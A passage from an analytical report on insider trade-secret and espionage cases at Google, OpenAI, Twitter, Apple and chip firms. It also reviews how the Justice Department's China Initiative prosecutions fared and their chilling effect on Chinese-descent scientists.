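The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Because the judge ruled after the verdict, an appeals court could restore the jury's findings without a new trial, but only if it decides that a reasonable jury could have found the necessary intent.

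In October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on a startup programme that had funded it, and on three related companies. It accused Zhisuan of knowingly engaging in or benefiting from significant theft of American trade secrets. The department could make that finding without proof of intent to help Beijing and without a jury's agreement.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the device at OpenAI

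On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company referred the matter to the FBI, and on 9 October agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident. He has pleaded not guilty, and the case has not gone to trial.

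Prosecutors allege that he wrapped the device in toilet paper before hiding it. They say cameras recorded him near the room several times and once inside it, apparently looking behind the television, although he wasn't authorized to attend meetings there. According to Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026), OpenAI's security team also found a second device in a bag he had left unattended. Prosecutors say he used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, calendars and people's locations, and that a chatbot account connected to his wife included questions about remote recording.

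The only charge is using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. It carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, and prosecutors can prove it without showing that anyone took a trade secret or acted for a foreign state. But the Justice Department's announcement quoted Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, on protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats". Readers could easily take his statement as an accusation of Saudi spying, which is not part of the charge.

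OpenAI said at the time that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. In November prosecutors added the allegations that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. They also say they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September. If so, he must have made some of them another way, because prosecutors date the device behind the television to about 28 September.

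Most of the public information about Saudi links comes from arguments over bail. Prosecutors said Alfozan was often in touch on WhatsApp with an unidentified member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to return home for a job on a new AI project. They also said the Saudi consulate had offered to help fund his release, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relayed WIRED's reporting. Job offers from home are legal, and many researchers abroad receive them. Prosecutors used the messages to argue that he might flee, which is a separate question from whether he recorded meetings for the Saudi government.

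The two sides also disagree about his family's departure. Prosecutors say the Saudi government paid for tickets for his wife and baby son, and that a member of the Saudi military then booked them a different flight. His lawyer says this man is a relative by marriage and that the wife left because of a visa problem, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). A government might help an arrested citizen's family to protect an agent or as ordinary consular help.

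Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept Alfozan in custody in October, citing concern about his Saudi ties, but ruled on 24 November that he could leave jail on a $1 million bond. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Jury selection begins on 20 January 2027.

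Alfozan was a permanent resident, so he was not a "foreign person" under US export rules. A lab that applied extra checks only to foreign persons would have treated him like an American citizen. To flag him by background, it would have had to screen by citizenship or birthplace, which would also have put many innocent colleagues under suspicion.

### Other insiders at technology companies

Prosecutors have proved that Saudi Arabia has recruited inside Silicon Valley before. In August 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, who had managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. The Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* describes charges that he and a Twitter engineer, Ali Alzabarah, gave Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia before the FBI could arrest him and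 has never stood trial. Abouammo, an American citizen, had received a luxury watch and large payments from a Saudi official. Nobody has publicly produced the kind of evidence against Alfozan that prosecutors had against Abouammo.

The case of Xiaolang Zhang at Apple looks more like Ding's. Zhang worked on Apple's self-driving car project and resigned in 2018, saying he would move to China and join Xpeng, an electric-car maker. Apple's security team examined his recent activity and found that he had taken confidential files. FBI agents arrested him at San Jose airport before he could fly to China. He pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft and received 120 days in prison. Prosecutors never alleged that he worked for the Chinese state.

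Chip companies have had similar thefts. Engineers who left the Taiwanese arm of Micron, an American memory-chip maker, took its secrets to United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), which was developing memory chips for the Chinese state-owned company Fujian Jinhua. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid $60 million. A judge sitting without a jury acquitted Fujian Jinhua of economic espionage and conspiracy, the Daily Journal reported. As in Ding's case, prosecutors could prove the theft, but the charge involving the Chinese state failed.

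Chenguang Gong, a dual US-Chinese citizen, transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company near Los Angeles. The Justice Department said they included technology for detecting missile launches. He had applied to Chinese talent programmes for years before taking that job. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, but he was not convicted of economic espionage.

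The state link is hard to prove in older industries too. According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, the Justice Department dropped its case mid-trial against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group accused of stealing DuPont's titanium-dioxide process. But in 2014 a jury had convicted Walter Liew, an American businessman, of economic espionage over the same technology. In 2021 another jury convicted Xiaorong You, a chemist who took formulas for can coatings from Coca-Cola and another employer. She had sought a Chinese state talent award in the same period, and her Chinese partner's project received government grants. Prosecutors can therefore win such cases against insiders when state support and theft overlap in time, which they failed to show with Ding.

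The allegations about Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, are at a much earlier stage. In November 2026 journalists reported an American intelligence assessment that alleged spying at the company, but prosecutors have charged nobody over it. The assessment may well be right, since intelligence analysts can use intercepts and informants that never reach a courtroom, but outsiders cannot check it. Two other cases involve hardware exports, not stolen designs. Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling inquiry, and American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

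### What hiring checks could have caught

| Case | State link alleged | State link proved | How it came to light | Could hiring checks have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and the GE engineer | Yes, China | Yes, at trial | The FBI learned of the engineer's trip | No, the approach came during his employment |
| Ding, Google | Yes, China | No; the judge overturned the verdict and prosecutors are appealing | Google noticed an upload, then reviewed old logs | Very unlikely, as he started copying three years after joining |
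| Alfozan, OpenAI | In bail arguments, but not in the charge | No; he awaits trial | Staff found a device | Unclear; a check might have found Saudi business ties, which are lawful |
| Abouammo, Twitter | Yes, Saudi Arabia | Yes, at trial | A government investigation | No, Saudi officials cultivated him during his employment |
| Zhang, Apple | No | No | Apple reviewed his activity when he resigned | No, he took the files shortly before leaving |
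| Micron's former engineers | Yes, through Fujian Jinhua | No; a judge acquitted the company | Micron alerted Taiwanese authorities | No, they took the files when changing jobs |
| Nvidia, November 2026 | In a reported intelligence assessment | No charges | Not public | Unknown |

None of these cases came to light through a hiring check, partly because a check that worked would have kept the person out of the company and so out of the table. But the dates also show that most of the misconduct started well after hiring, so a background check at hiring would have found little. Gong is perhaps the best candidate for an exception, because he applied to talent programmes before he joined the company. But an employer would probably have learned of those applications only by asking him and getting an honest answer.

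Employers and investigators mostly noticed what people did. Ding uploaded documents, Zhang took files on his way out, and Alfozan allegedly entered a room he wasn't authorized to use. The FBI's brochure lists signs like these, which logs and cameras can confirm. As far as the public record shows, the brochure's signs about family, money trouble and foreign contacts did not expose anyone at the AI and chip companies.

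These cases support some of the agencies' warnings. The Xu and Abouammo trials show that foreign officials recruit employees with payments and flattering attention, and Ding's application shows that people who steal technology may seek support from Chinese talent programmes. There is much less evidence for the warning about planted researchers. American prosecutors have not publicly proved that any foreign service sent someone to take a job at an AI lab. In the most common pattern at AI and chip companies, an employee takes files to a new employer or their own startup.

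The handful of convictions for taking technology to China can't show how risky Chinese-born employees are, though supporters of stricter hiring rules may point out that most of those convicted were born in China. Measuring the risk would require comparing the number of Chinese-born employees who stole secrets with the many thousands who did not, and doing the same for everyone else. The pattern is partly to be expected, since someone who wants to found a company in China usually has ties to the country. The FBI's focus on China also raises the count.

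### Do undetected cases change the picture?

Court cases surely understate the amount of spying. Intelligence services try to avoid detection, and a good agent would leave fewer traces than Ding did. Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet Google, which has some of the best security staff in the industry, missed his uploads for more than a year. Companies may also keep quiet about a breach, as OpenAI did in 2023, and prosecutors may drop a case to protect an informant. Anyone who waits for many convictions before improving security may act only after the most valuable material has been stolen.

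These arguments show that the record is incomplete, but not how incomplete. Suppose that Ding is the only proven case so far at the leading AI developers. If investigators catch one insider thief in ten, the simplest estimate is ten thieves in total, but with only one case, a standard 95 percent range would run from Ding alone to more than fifty. If investigators catch half of them, the simplest estimate falls to two. Nobody knows the detection rate, so the same record fits both a serious hidden problem and a very small one. These estimates also count thieves of every kind, so they don't show how many work for a foreign state.

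The argument also doesn't establish who the undetected insiders are. They might be Chinese engineers or American citizens with debts, like some of the worst spies in US government history. A trained agent would be more likely than Ding to have a clean background, so screening would be less likely to catch one. The possibility of hidden spies is therefore a better reason to limit what each employee can copy and to watch for unusual transfers than to turn away applicants from particular countries.

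Labs could reduce the uncertainty. Google found most of Ding's uploads by checking old logs once it had a reason to look. A lab could do the same for a random sample of current and departing staff, whatever their nationality, and share the number of thefts with other labs without naming anyone. A careful review that found little would be better evidence about stolen files than the few convictions or the warnings, though it would not rule out leaks through conversations, photographs or memorised ideas.

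## What was the China Initiative, and how did its cases end?

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, organized its search for stolen technology around one country. Its prosecutors won some serious theft and espionage cases. They also charged university scientists with hiding ties to China, and many of those charges failed. AI labs now hear similar warnings about Chinese recruitment, and the initiative's court record shows what happened when investigators acted on such suspicions against individual researchers.

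### How the department organised itself around one country

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the initiative on 1 November 2018. According to the law professor Margaret Lewis in *Criminalizing China*, he said that Chinese economic espionage was increasing rapidly and that "enough is enough".

The initiative set priorities for prosecutors and grouped the cases under one name, but it created no new crimes. The Justice Department's National Security Division ran it, with a steering committee that included five US attorneys (the chief federal prosecutors of their districts), the head of the Criminal Division and a senior FBI official. The Department of Justice (2021) listed ten goals on its website. One was to identify important trade-secret cases and give them enough resources. Others covered foreign investment, telecommunications supply chains, unregistered lobbying for China, and bribery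 by Chinese companies that compete with American ones. These problems are linked only by China, and they fall under different laws and need different expertise.

Another of the department's goals was to develop a strategy against "non-traditional collectors", and it gave researchers in laboratories and universities as examples. It also wanted to educate universities about Chinese influence and give US attorneys material for outreach in their districts, so the programme that prosecuted employees was also meant to warn their employers.

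To justify this focus, the department said that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60 percent of trade-secret cases had at least some connection to China. Like the FBI's case counts, both figures partly reflect where investigators chose to look. The 80 percent figure is also based on allegations rather than convictions.

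The programme soon focused more on academics. MIT Technology Review found that none of the cases prosecutors brought in 2018 were about "research integrity", but 16 of the 31 they brought in 2020 were. In a typical research integrity case, prosecutors accused a scientist of hiding a Chinese job, grant or affiliation from a university, a funding agency or the visa authorities. They usually charged false statements or wire fraud, neither of which requires proof that anything secret reached China. Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to cheat someone out of money or property.

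### Why the counts differ

Chu and Hirono (2025), two Democratic members of Congress, complained in a letter to colleagues that the Justice Department never explained how it decided which cases belonged to the initiative. As a result, nobody can give a definitive total number of cases.

The most thorough public record is the database that Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao built for MIT Technology Review. They took names from the department's press releases and looked up each case in the federal courts' online files. The releases and the court documents "sometimes did not really match", they said in The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review* (2021). By December 2021 they had found 77 cases against 148 people:

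- Nineteen cases, about a quarter, included a charge of economic espionage or trade-secret theft.
- About 88 percent of the people charged, or 130, were of Chinese heritage.
- Forty people had pleaded guilty or lost at trial.
- Ninety-five still faced charges, and prosecutors could not pursue 71 of them because they were missing or beyond extradition.

Forty of the 53 people whose cases had finished were convicted, or about 75 percent. The charges against the other 13 failed. Critics often quote the forty convictions as a success rate of about a quarter, which is unfair to the prosecutors because most of the cases without a conviction were still open. Still, 75 percent is poor by federal standards. The Pew Research Center found that in 2018 about 90 percent of federal defendants pleaded guilty and 8 percent had their cases dismissed. But 53 is a small number, and some of the best-known cases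 ended later, some with convictions and others without.

The share of defendants with Chinese heritage is also hard to interpret. Many of these defendants were hackers or officials living in China, and any programme aimed at the Chinese government would charge such people. To find out whether prosecutors treated similar scientists differently, researchers would have to compare scientists who hid a Chinese job with those who hid a German or Israeli one. There are very few cases of the second kind, because the department had no equivalent programme for a country like Germany.

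The department's list of cases grew from 39 examples in March 2020, according to Lewis, to 71 prosecutions on 14 June 2021, according to APA Justice's *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*. APA Justice, an advocacy group, counted 24 scientists in 23 cases, including some that it believed were part of the initiative but that the department had never listed. In November 2021, shortly after MIT Technology Review asked about the list, the department removed 39 defendants from it. The version dated 19 November has no entry for Anming Hu, a professor whom a judge had acquitted two months earlier. It does list the indictment of Gang Chen, an MIT professor, although the reporters had said that his case was missing from the site.

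The list also included work that had little to do with the initiative. Its entries began in April 2018, seven months before the launch. It presented Hao Zhang's 2020 conviction for economic espionage as a result of the initiative, but prosecutors had charged him in 2015. Some entries weren't prosecutions, such as advice to telecommunications regulators about an undersea cable. The page is better read as publicity than as a statistical record. The Department of Justice said in written answers that its press office maintained the page.

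### Anming Hu and the agent's testimony

Anming Hu, a Canadian citizen born in China, researched nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee. He had worked on NASA projects and also worked part-time at Beijing University of Technology. Congress had barred NASA from spending money on joint work with China or Chinese-owned companies, and NASA applied the ban to Chinese universities. In February 2020 prosecutors charged Hu with three counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements, alleging that he had hidden his Beijing post to get NASA money.

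In June 2021, the case became the first of the initiative's academic cases to go to trial. According to Jamie Satterfield's courtroom reports for the Knoxville News Sentinel, the lead FBI agent, Kujtim Sadiku, testified under questioning by Hu's lawyer that the case began when he found Hu through an internet search and relied on a machine translation of a Chinese document. He admitted that he had falsely told university officials that Hu was linked to the Chinese military, and that he had used false information to put Hu on the no-fly list. Agents watched Hu and his son for nearly two years and pressed Hu to spy for the United States, but they never found evidence that he had spied for China.

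The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial. Prosecutors wanted to try Hu again, but in September 2021 Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted him on every count. Varlan found no evidence from which a rational jury could conclude that Hu had meant to cheat NASA. The agency had received the research it paid for, and the university's staff had not understood the China restriction to cover a professor's outside post. Hu had also mentioned the Beijing university in some of his paperwork, which makes it less likely that he was trying to hide the post.

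Sadiku's conversation with university officials was the kind of outreach the FBI now offers AI companies. The university cooperated with the investigation, suspended Hu after his arrest and later dismissed him. It offered him his job back after his acquittal.

### Gang Chen and the ties he did not have to disclose

In January 2021, FBI agents arrested Gang Chen, a Chinese-born mechanical engineer and American citizen who had taught at MIT since 2001. Prosecutors accused him of failing to tell the Department of Energy about Chinese contracts, appointments and awards when he applied for a grant. Andrew Lelling, then US attorney for Massachusetts, told reporters that the case was about "loyalty to China" as well as greed, although disloyalty is not a crime and Chen was not charged with spying.

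Colleagues at MIT were outraged, The Wire China reported, and their reaction differed markedly from the response to Charles Lieber's arrest at Harvard. Prosecutors had emphasised $19 million from a university in Shenzhen. MIT's president replied that the money went to MIT for a joint research centre, not to Chen.

Prosecutors dropped the whole case against Chen in January 2022 for lack of evidence, according to AAJA Voices' *It won’t take long until it’s my turn*. Department of Energy officials had told them that the grant form he completed in 2017 did not require him to list the positions he had left out, and that the department would have funded him even if he had listed them. This information, which prosecutors could have sought before arresting him, left them with no false answer that could have changed the department's decision.

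### Franklin Tao's ten counts

The case against Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, took much longer to fail. It began when a visiting scholar, angry about credit for a paper, demanded $300,000 from Tao and threatened to report him as a "tech spy". She told him that this kind of espionage "was a popular topic these days with the FBI". When he ignored her, she sent the FBI an anonymous tip and later impersonated other people to make more accusations. In the appeal ruling *United States of America v. Feng Tao*, Judge Moritz (2024) recounts that the FBI opened an espionage investigation and found no evidence of espionage.

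Investigators did learn that Tao might have taken a second full-time professorship, at Fuzhou University in China, and hidden it from the University of Kansas. So prosecutors charged him with fraud and false statements instead.

| Stage | What happened | Counts left |
|---|---|---|
| Indictments | Seven counts of wire fraud and three of false statements | 10 |
| Before trial | Prosecutors dropped one count of each kind | 8 |
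| Verdict, 2022 | The jury acquitted Tao on four counts and convicted him on three of wire fraud and one of false statements | 4 |
| After the verdict | The trial judge threw out the wire-fraud convictions because prosecutors had not proved a scheme to take money or property | 1 |
| Appeal, July 2024 | The appeals court reversed the false-statement conviction | 0 |

The last count concerned a form Tao gave the university in September 2018, on which he left the section for outside work blank. To convict him, prosecutors had to show that the false answer was material, meaning it could have influenced a decision by a federal agency. But the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation had already approved his grants, and the university never applied for another on his behalf. "There were no proposals pending", Moritz wrote, so there was no decision for the form to influence.

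One of the three appeal judges dissented, arguing that the conviction could stand because Tao had hidden the type of information that funding agencies want when they award grants. Another panel might well have upheld it on that reasoning.

Tao was the victim of a false tip, but he had also accepted a place in a Chinese talent programme, recruited students for a laboratory in Fuzhou and told a Kansas colleague that the offer came from a German university. He acknowledged to another colleague that saying nothing would be "problematic" if anyone looked into it. The university had good reason to discipline him if he was secretly working elsewhere. But prosecutors presented more than 30 witnesses and nearly 400 exhibits over almost two weeks and didn't prove a federal crime.

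### The visiting researchers' visas

In the summer of 2020 the FBI arrested five Chinese scientists visiting American universities. Prosecutors accused them of visa fraud for concealing ties to China's military. Lee (2021) reported for Reuters that four also faced other charges and that all five pleaded not guilty. One of them, Wang Xin, had been studying metabolism and obesity at the University of California, San Francisco, and was still in jail a year after his arrest.

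The visa form asked applicants whether they had ever served in the military. China's military runs hospitals and medical schools whose staff include uniformed civilians, and it wasn't obvious how these civilians should answer. An FBI draft report from April 2021 acknowledged that the question might be unclear. Defence lawyers received the report shortly before one of the trials was due to start, and in July 2021 prosecutors dropped all five cases. Officials also pointed out that the defendants had already spent about as long in detention or under restrictions as they would have served if convicted.

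The arrests probably affected China's military programmes. John Demers, who then ran the National Security Division, said more than 1,000 researchers with military ties left the United States afterwards. If he was right, the department could regard the arrests as a success even without a conviction. But the fact that they left doesn't show what those researchers had been doing, and criminal charges are a harsh way to correct an ambiguous question on a form.

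### The convictions that held

Prosecutors did much better when they had evidence of stolen secrets or a Chinese handler. The initiative's list includes Yanjun Xu, the Chinese intelligence officer who tried to get jet-engine secrets, and Xiaorong You, the chemist who took formulas for can coatings. It also includes Yu Zhou and Li Chen, a married couple who worked at a children's hospital in Ohio. They conspired to steal research on exosomes, tiny particles that cells release and that can help doctors detect disease, and sold it through a company in China. Both pleaded guilty. Zhou received 33 months in prison and Chen received 30.

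Two convictions on the list involved methods that intelligence officers teach. Xuehua Peng, a Californian, collected memory cards from hiding places and carried them to China's Ministry of State Security, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean, used a fake consultancy to find Americans who would write reports for Chinese intelligence, much as the June 2026 bulletin on fake recruiters describes. He pleaded guilty to acting as an unregistered foreign agent.

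Some academics had also lied. Song Guo Zheng, a professor of rheumatology in Ohio, admitted making false statements about Chinese support for his immunology research. He received 37 months in prison and had to repay more than $3.4 million to the National Institutes of Health. James Patrick Lewis, a physicist at West Virginia University, admitted defrauding the university after he joined a Chinese talent programme. He had asked for leave to look after a new baby but planned to use it to work in China.

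The best-known conviction is that of Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who joined China's Thousand Talents programme through Wuhan University of Technology and was paid partly in cash. He denied this when federal officials asked. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of false statements and tax offences, and in April 2023 a judge sentenced him to time served (two days in prison), six months of home confinement and a fine. Lieber is not of Chinese descent, so defenders of the initiative could cite his case as proof that it targeted conduct rather than ethnicity. The China Project's *TikTok is the focus of U.S. lawmakers* called his prosecution "a case of economic espionage", although prosecutors never charged him with that crime.

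In another case, Mingqing Xiao, a mathematician in Illinois, defeated all the charges about his grants, but a jury convicted him of tax-related offences over a Chinese bank account. Prosecutors also charged Baimadajie Angwang, a New York police officer and army reservist, with acting as a Chinese agent, but dropped the case in January 2023.

Prosecutors tended to succeed when someone had taken a secret, worked for Chinese intelligence or lied in answer to a direct question, but not when the accusation was that a scientist had left information off a form.

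### Why the research cases failed

The initiative's focus on China made weak tips look stronger. A complaint about authorship would normally go to a university committee, but the scholar who reported Tao understood that adding the word "spy" would bring in the FBI. Tao had real ties to China, as most scientists who grew up there do, through former teachers, classmates and invitations. When investigators found no espionage, they could still search years of forms for an omission. Few busy academics could be sure of passing such a search, but the initiative gave agents a reason to run it mainly on those with links to China.

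Officials also had reasons to want a steady supply of cases. In 2020 Politico reported that the department wanted all 94 US attorneys' offices to take part, and Lewis notes that Wray repeatedly cited the growing number of China investigations that year. Economic espionage takes years to investigate and is hard to prove, so an office under pressure to contribute would be tempted to bring cases over incomplete grant forms, which are easy to find. However, nobody has produced an order to charge innocent people, and a prosecutor's career suffers if trials fail.

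Lelling, who had served on the initiative's steering committee and whose office had charged both Chen and Lieber, came to a similar view. In December 2021, after leaving government, he wrote that the initiative had "drifted" and in some ways "lost its focus", and that the department should shut parts of it down.

Confusing rules made omissions more common. Agencies asked about foreign support in different ways, and their questions changed as concern about China grew. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2020 that the Department of Energy had no agency-wide policy on researchers' conflicts of interest. Moritz found no evidence of such a policy in the record of Tao's trial either. An investigator who judged old forms by newer rules could think a scientist had concealed something when the scientist had followed the instructions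 at the time.

Agents often understood little about how science works. Professors review foreign grants, advise foreign students and collect honorary titles, and universities usually reward them for it. An FBI agent trained to look for secret relationships could easily misread this activity. Most of the academics in these cases did basic research and published the results. The clearest technical error came before the initiative, in 2015, when prosecutors accused Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, of sending China the design of a restricted device called a pocket heater. They dropped the case after experts, including one of the device's inventors, explained that the drawings showed something else.

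Criminal law was also poorly suited to many of these disputes. A funding agency can demand a correction, suspend a grant or ask for its money back. The Van Andel Research Institute in Michigan, which is on the department's list, paid $5.5 million to settle civil claims that it had failed to disclose Chinese grants to two of its researchers. The department could evidently settle this kind of dispute for money when the accused was an institution, so Chu and Hirono are not quite right to say that prosecutors brought criminal charges in every case instead of using such remedies. Inkstick's *An Elegy for the Justice Department’s China Initiative* argues that failures to disclose foreign ties should not lead to criminal charges unless someone also took secrets or sensitive data. That rule would have spared Hu, Chen and Tao, as well as Lieber, who lied to investigators.

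### The department's defence, and why it stopped

The department always maintained that the threat justified the programme. In November 2020 Wray called Chinese theft "part of a coordinated campaign by the Chinese government", in remarks that the USC US-China Institute reproduces. The convictions of Xu, You and Peng support his claim that state-backed theft occurred, but they don't show that prosecutors needed a programme focused on one country to win those cases, some of which predated the initiative.

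Matthew Olsen, head of the Justice Department's National Security Division under President Biden, reviewed the initiative and announced its end on 23 February 2022 in a speech at George Mason University, *Countering Nation-State Threats*. "I have concluded that this initiative is not the right approach", he said (Olsen, 2022). He explained that civil-rights groups believed the programme fed bias against people of Chinese descent, at a time of rising anti-Asian hate crime, and that scientists said the grant cases were creating a "chilling atmosphere". He said mistrust of the department could also harm security, because Beijing targets Chinese communities in America and the department needs them to report threats. He also wanted a strategy that covered every hostile state, because Russia, Iran and North Korea were dangerous too.

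Olsen said the department had acted on genuine security concerns, but that grouping cases under one name had helped create a "harmful perception" of a lower standard for people with ties to China. He did not admit that the department had discriminated against anyone. Critics found his account too generous, since Hu's problem had been an agent's false statements, not perception.

His new rules for research cases addressed the failures more directly. The National Security Division would supervise such cases and check the evidence of intent and materiality before prosecutors brought charges. Prosecutors had failed to prove intent against Hu and lacked evidence of materiality in the cases of Chen and Tao. The division would also ask whether a case had a real connection to national or economic security, and whether a civil or administrative remedy would be enough. Scientists who voluntarily corrected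 old disclosures would be less likely to face prosecution. Even so, prosecutors went ahead with Tao's trial a month after the speech and defended his last conviction until 2024.

*A Year Later, Reports of the China Initiative’s “Death” May Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a review by the law firm Dechert, found that the Justice Department was still pursuing China-related espionage and trade-secret theft cases. The department had given up the initiative's name and some of the technical cases that had drawn the most criticism. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, after the initiative had ended.

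### Attempts to bring it back

Many Republicans thought ending the programme was a mistake. In September 2024 the House debated a bill by Lance Gooden of Texas to create a "CCP Initiative", named after the Chinese Communist Party. Gooden called the party "the single greatest threat to the American people", according to the Congressional Record (2024). The House passed the bill with 237 votes, mostly from Republicans, but it failed in the Senate, Asia Times reported. Gooden and Senator Rick Scott of Florida reintroduced it in February 2025.

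Supporters also tried to revive the initiative through the annual spending bills. In 2025 the House Appropriations Committee proposed directing the National Security Division to re-establish an office to counter Chinese espionage and influence, and called the decision to end the initiative "deeply irresponsible". The committee approved the package by 34 votes to 28 that September, but negotiators removed the instruction before the final vote, according to Samson's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (2026). The House passed the funding bill without it on 8 January 2026. Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026) credits the removal to a campaign by more than 1,000 researchers and their allies, though Congress had also rejected similar wording in the two previous years.

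Gooden's bill got further. The House Judiciary Committee approved it by 14 votes to 9 on 26 March 2026, according to WTFVote's *Protect America’s Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act*, and sent it to the full House in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026) repeats the 2018 goal on non-traditional collectors almost word for word. The bill would give the programme its own resources for six years, separate from those for work on other hostile states.

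Under the bill, anyone who gathers sensitive technology or information "for the benefit of" a foreign government counts as a non-traditional collector. The definition doesn't mention intent, which prosecutors must prove for economic espionage. Although the definition would not create a crime, it would guide agents in choosing whom to investigate, and a researcher whose work happened to help China might fit it. The bill also requires a yearly report to Congress on ten subjects, including how well the government shares information about espionage with private companies. The report need not include the number of cases that prosecutors drop or lose, so Congress could fund the programme for six years without learning whether it was repeating the old mistakes.

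The bill was still awaiting a full House vote in late August, according to the legislation tracker Modern Action. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will lead the next Congress, according to PBS News' *Trump's Justice Department faces a new era of scrutiny* (2026), so a revival of the initiative by law is much less likely after that date.

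The administration could revive the initiative without a law, however. Sessions created it with an announcement, and a later attorney general could do the same or bring similar cases without naming a programme. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, believes this has already happened. In June 2026 he described a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers with links to China and called it "China Initiative 2.0", according to Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*. Fisher sees only the clients who come to him, so his impression may not hold nationally, and he said most of the investigations had not yet led to charges.

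## What did the China Initiative do to scientists and recruitment?

Prosecutors charged about 150 people under the China Initiative, but many more scientists wondered whether they might be next. When people give up lawful activity because they fear suspicion or prosecution, lawyers call it a chilling effect. Several research teams have tried to measure this effect on scientists of Chinese descent, and found widespread fear and some loss of talent and research. It is much harder to say how much of this the initiative caused, because relations with China were already worsening before it began in 2018 and the pandemic followed soon after.

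### Fear and departures

The best-known survey comes from Xie, Lin and colleagues, who published *Caught in the crossfire* in 2023. Between December 2021 and March 2022, 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent working in the United States answered questions online. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the study, gives these results:

- 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers.
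- 65 percent worried about collaborating with China.
- 61 percent had considered leaving the United States.
- 45 percent of those with federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more.

Of the 445 people who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 percent said they feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. That fear was reasonable, because prosecutors at the time were treating incomplete forms as crimes. Engineers and computer scientists were among the most likely to feel afraid and to avoid grants.

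The percentages probably overstate how common these feelings were. The respondents were not a random sample, and scientists who felt strongly had more reason to take part. The survey also ran while Charles Lieber's conviction and the collapse of the case against Gang Chen were in the news. Respondents also had reasons for fear besides government investigations. In the previous year, 83 percent had experienced insults outside work, and 65 percent chose anti-Asian hate and violence as a reason for feeling unsafe, compared with 67 percent who chose government investigations.

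Xie and colleagues also counted departures, using a database of more than 200 million scientific papers. They looked for authors with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later from one abroad, and found 19,955 between 2010 and 2021. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621 over that period. Stanford SCCEI reports a 75 percent increase after the initiative began in 2018. If that figure compares 2021 with 2018, departures grew by about 7 percent a year before the initiative and about 20 percent a year afterwards.

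Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because the number of Chinese scientists in the United States was also rising. The count doesn't show what share of them left. It also includes people who always meant to go home after a few years of training.

Better jobs in China could explain why scientists' moves there quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but not why moves to other countries nearly doubled. In 2010, about 430 of the scientists who left went to mainland China or Hong Kong and about 470 went elsewhere. In 2021, about 1,760 went to China and about 860 went elsewhere.

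### Research after the investigations

In August 2018, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign support. By July 2021, the NIH had investigated at least 214 scientists, and about 90 percent of the cases concerned money or activities in China. Some scientists lost their funding or their jobs, but few faced criminal investigations.

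In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied how this scrutiny affected researchers who had worked with China. They compared two groups of American life scientists: 35,140 who had published with a partner in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 who had worked only with partners in other foreign countries. They measured how each group's output changed after 2018 and subtracted one change from the other. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected both groups equally.

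The scientists with Chinese partners published 2.1 percent fewer papers than the comparison would predict, and their papers received 10.1 percent fewer citations. They had each been publishing about six papers a year on average, so the loss was roughly one paper per scientist every eight years. The drop in citations is harder to interpret, because their work may have become less influential or scientists in China may have cited American papers less often.

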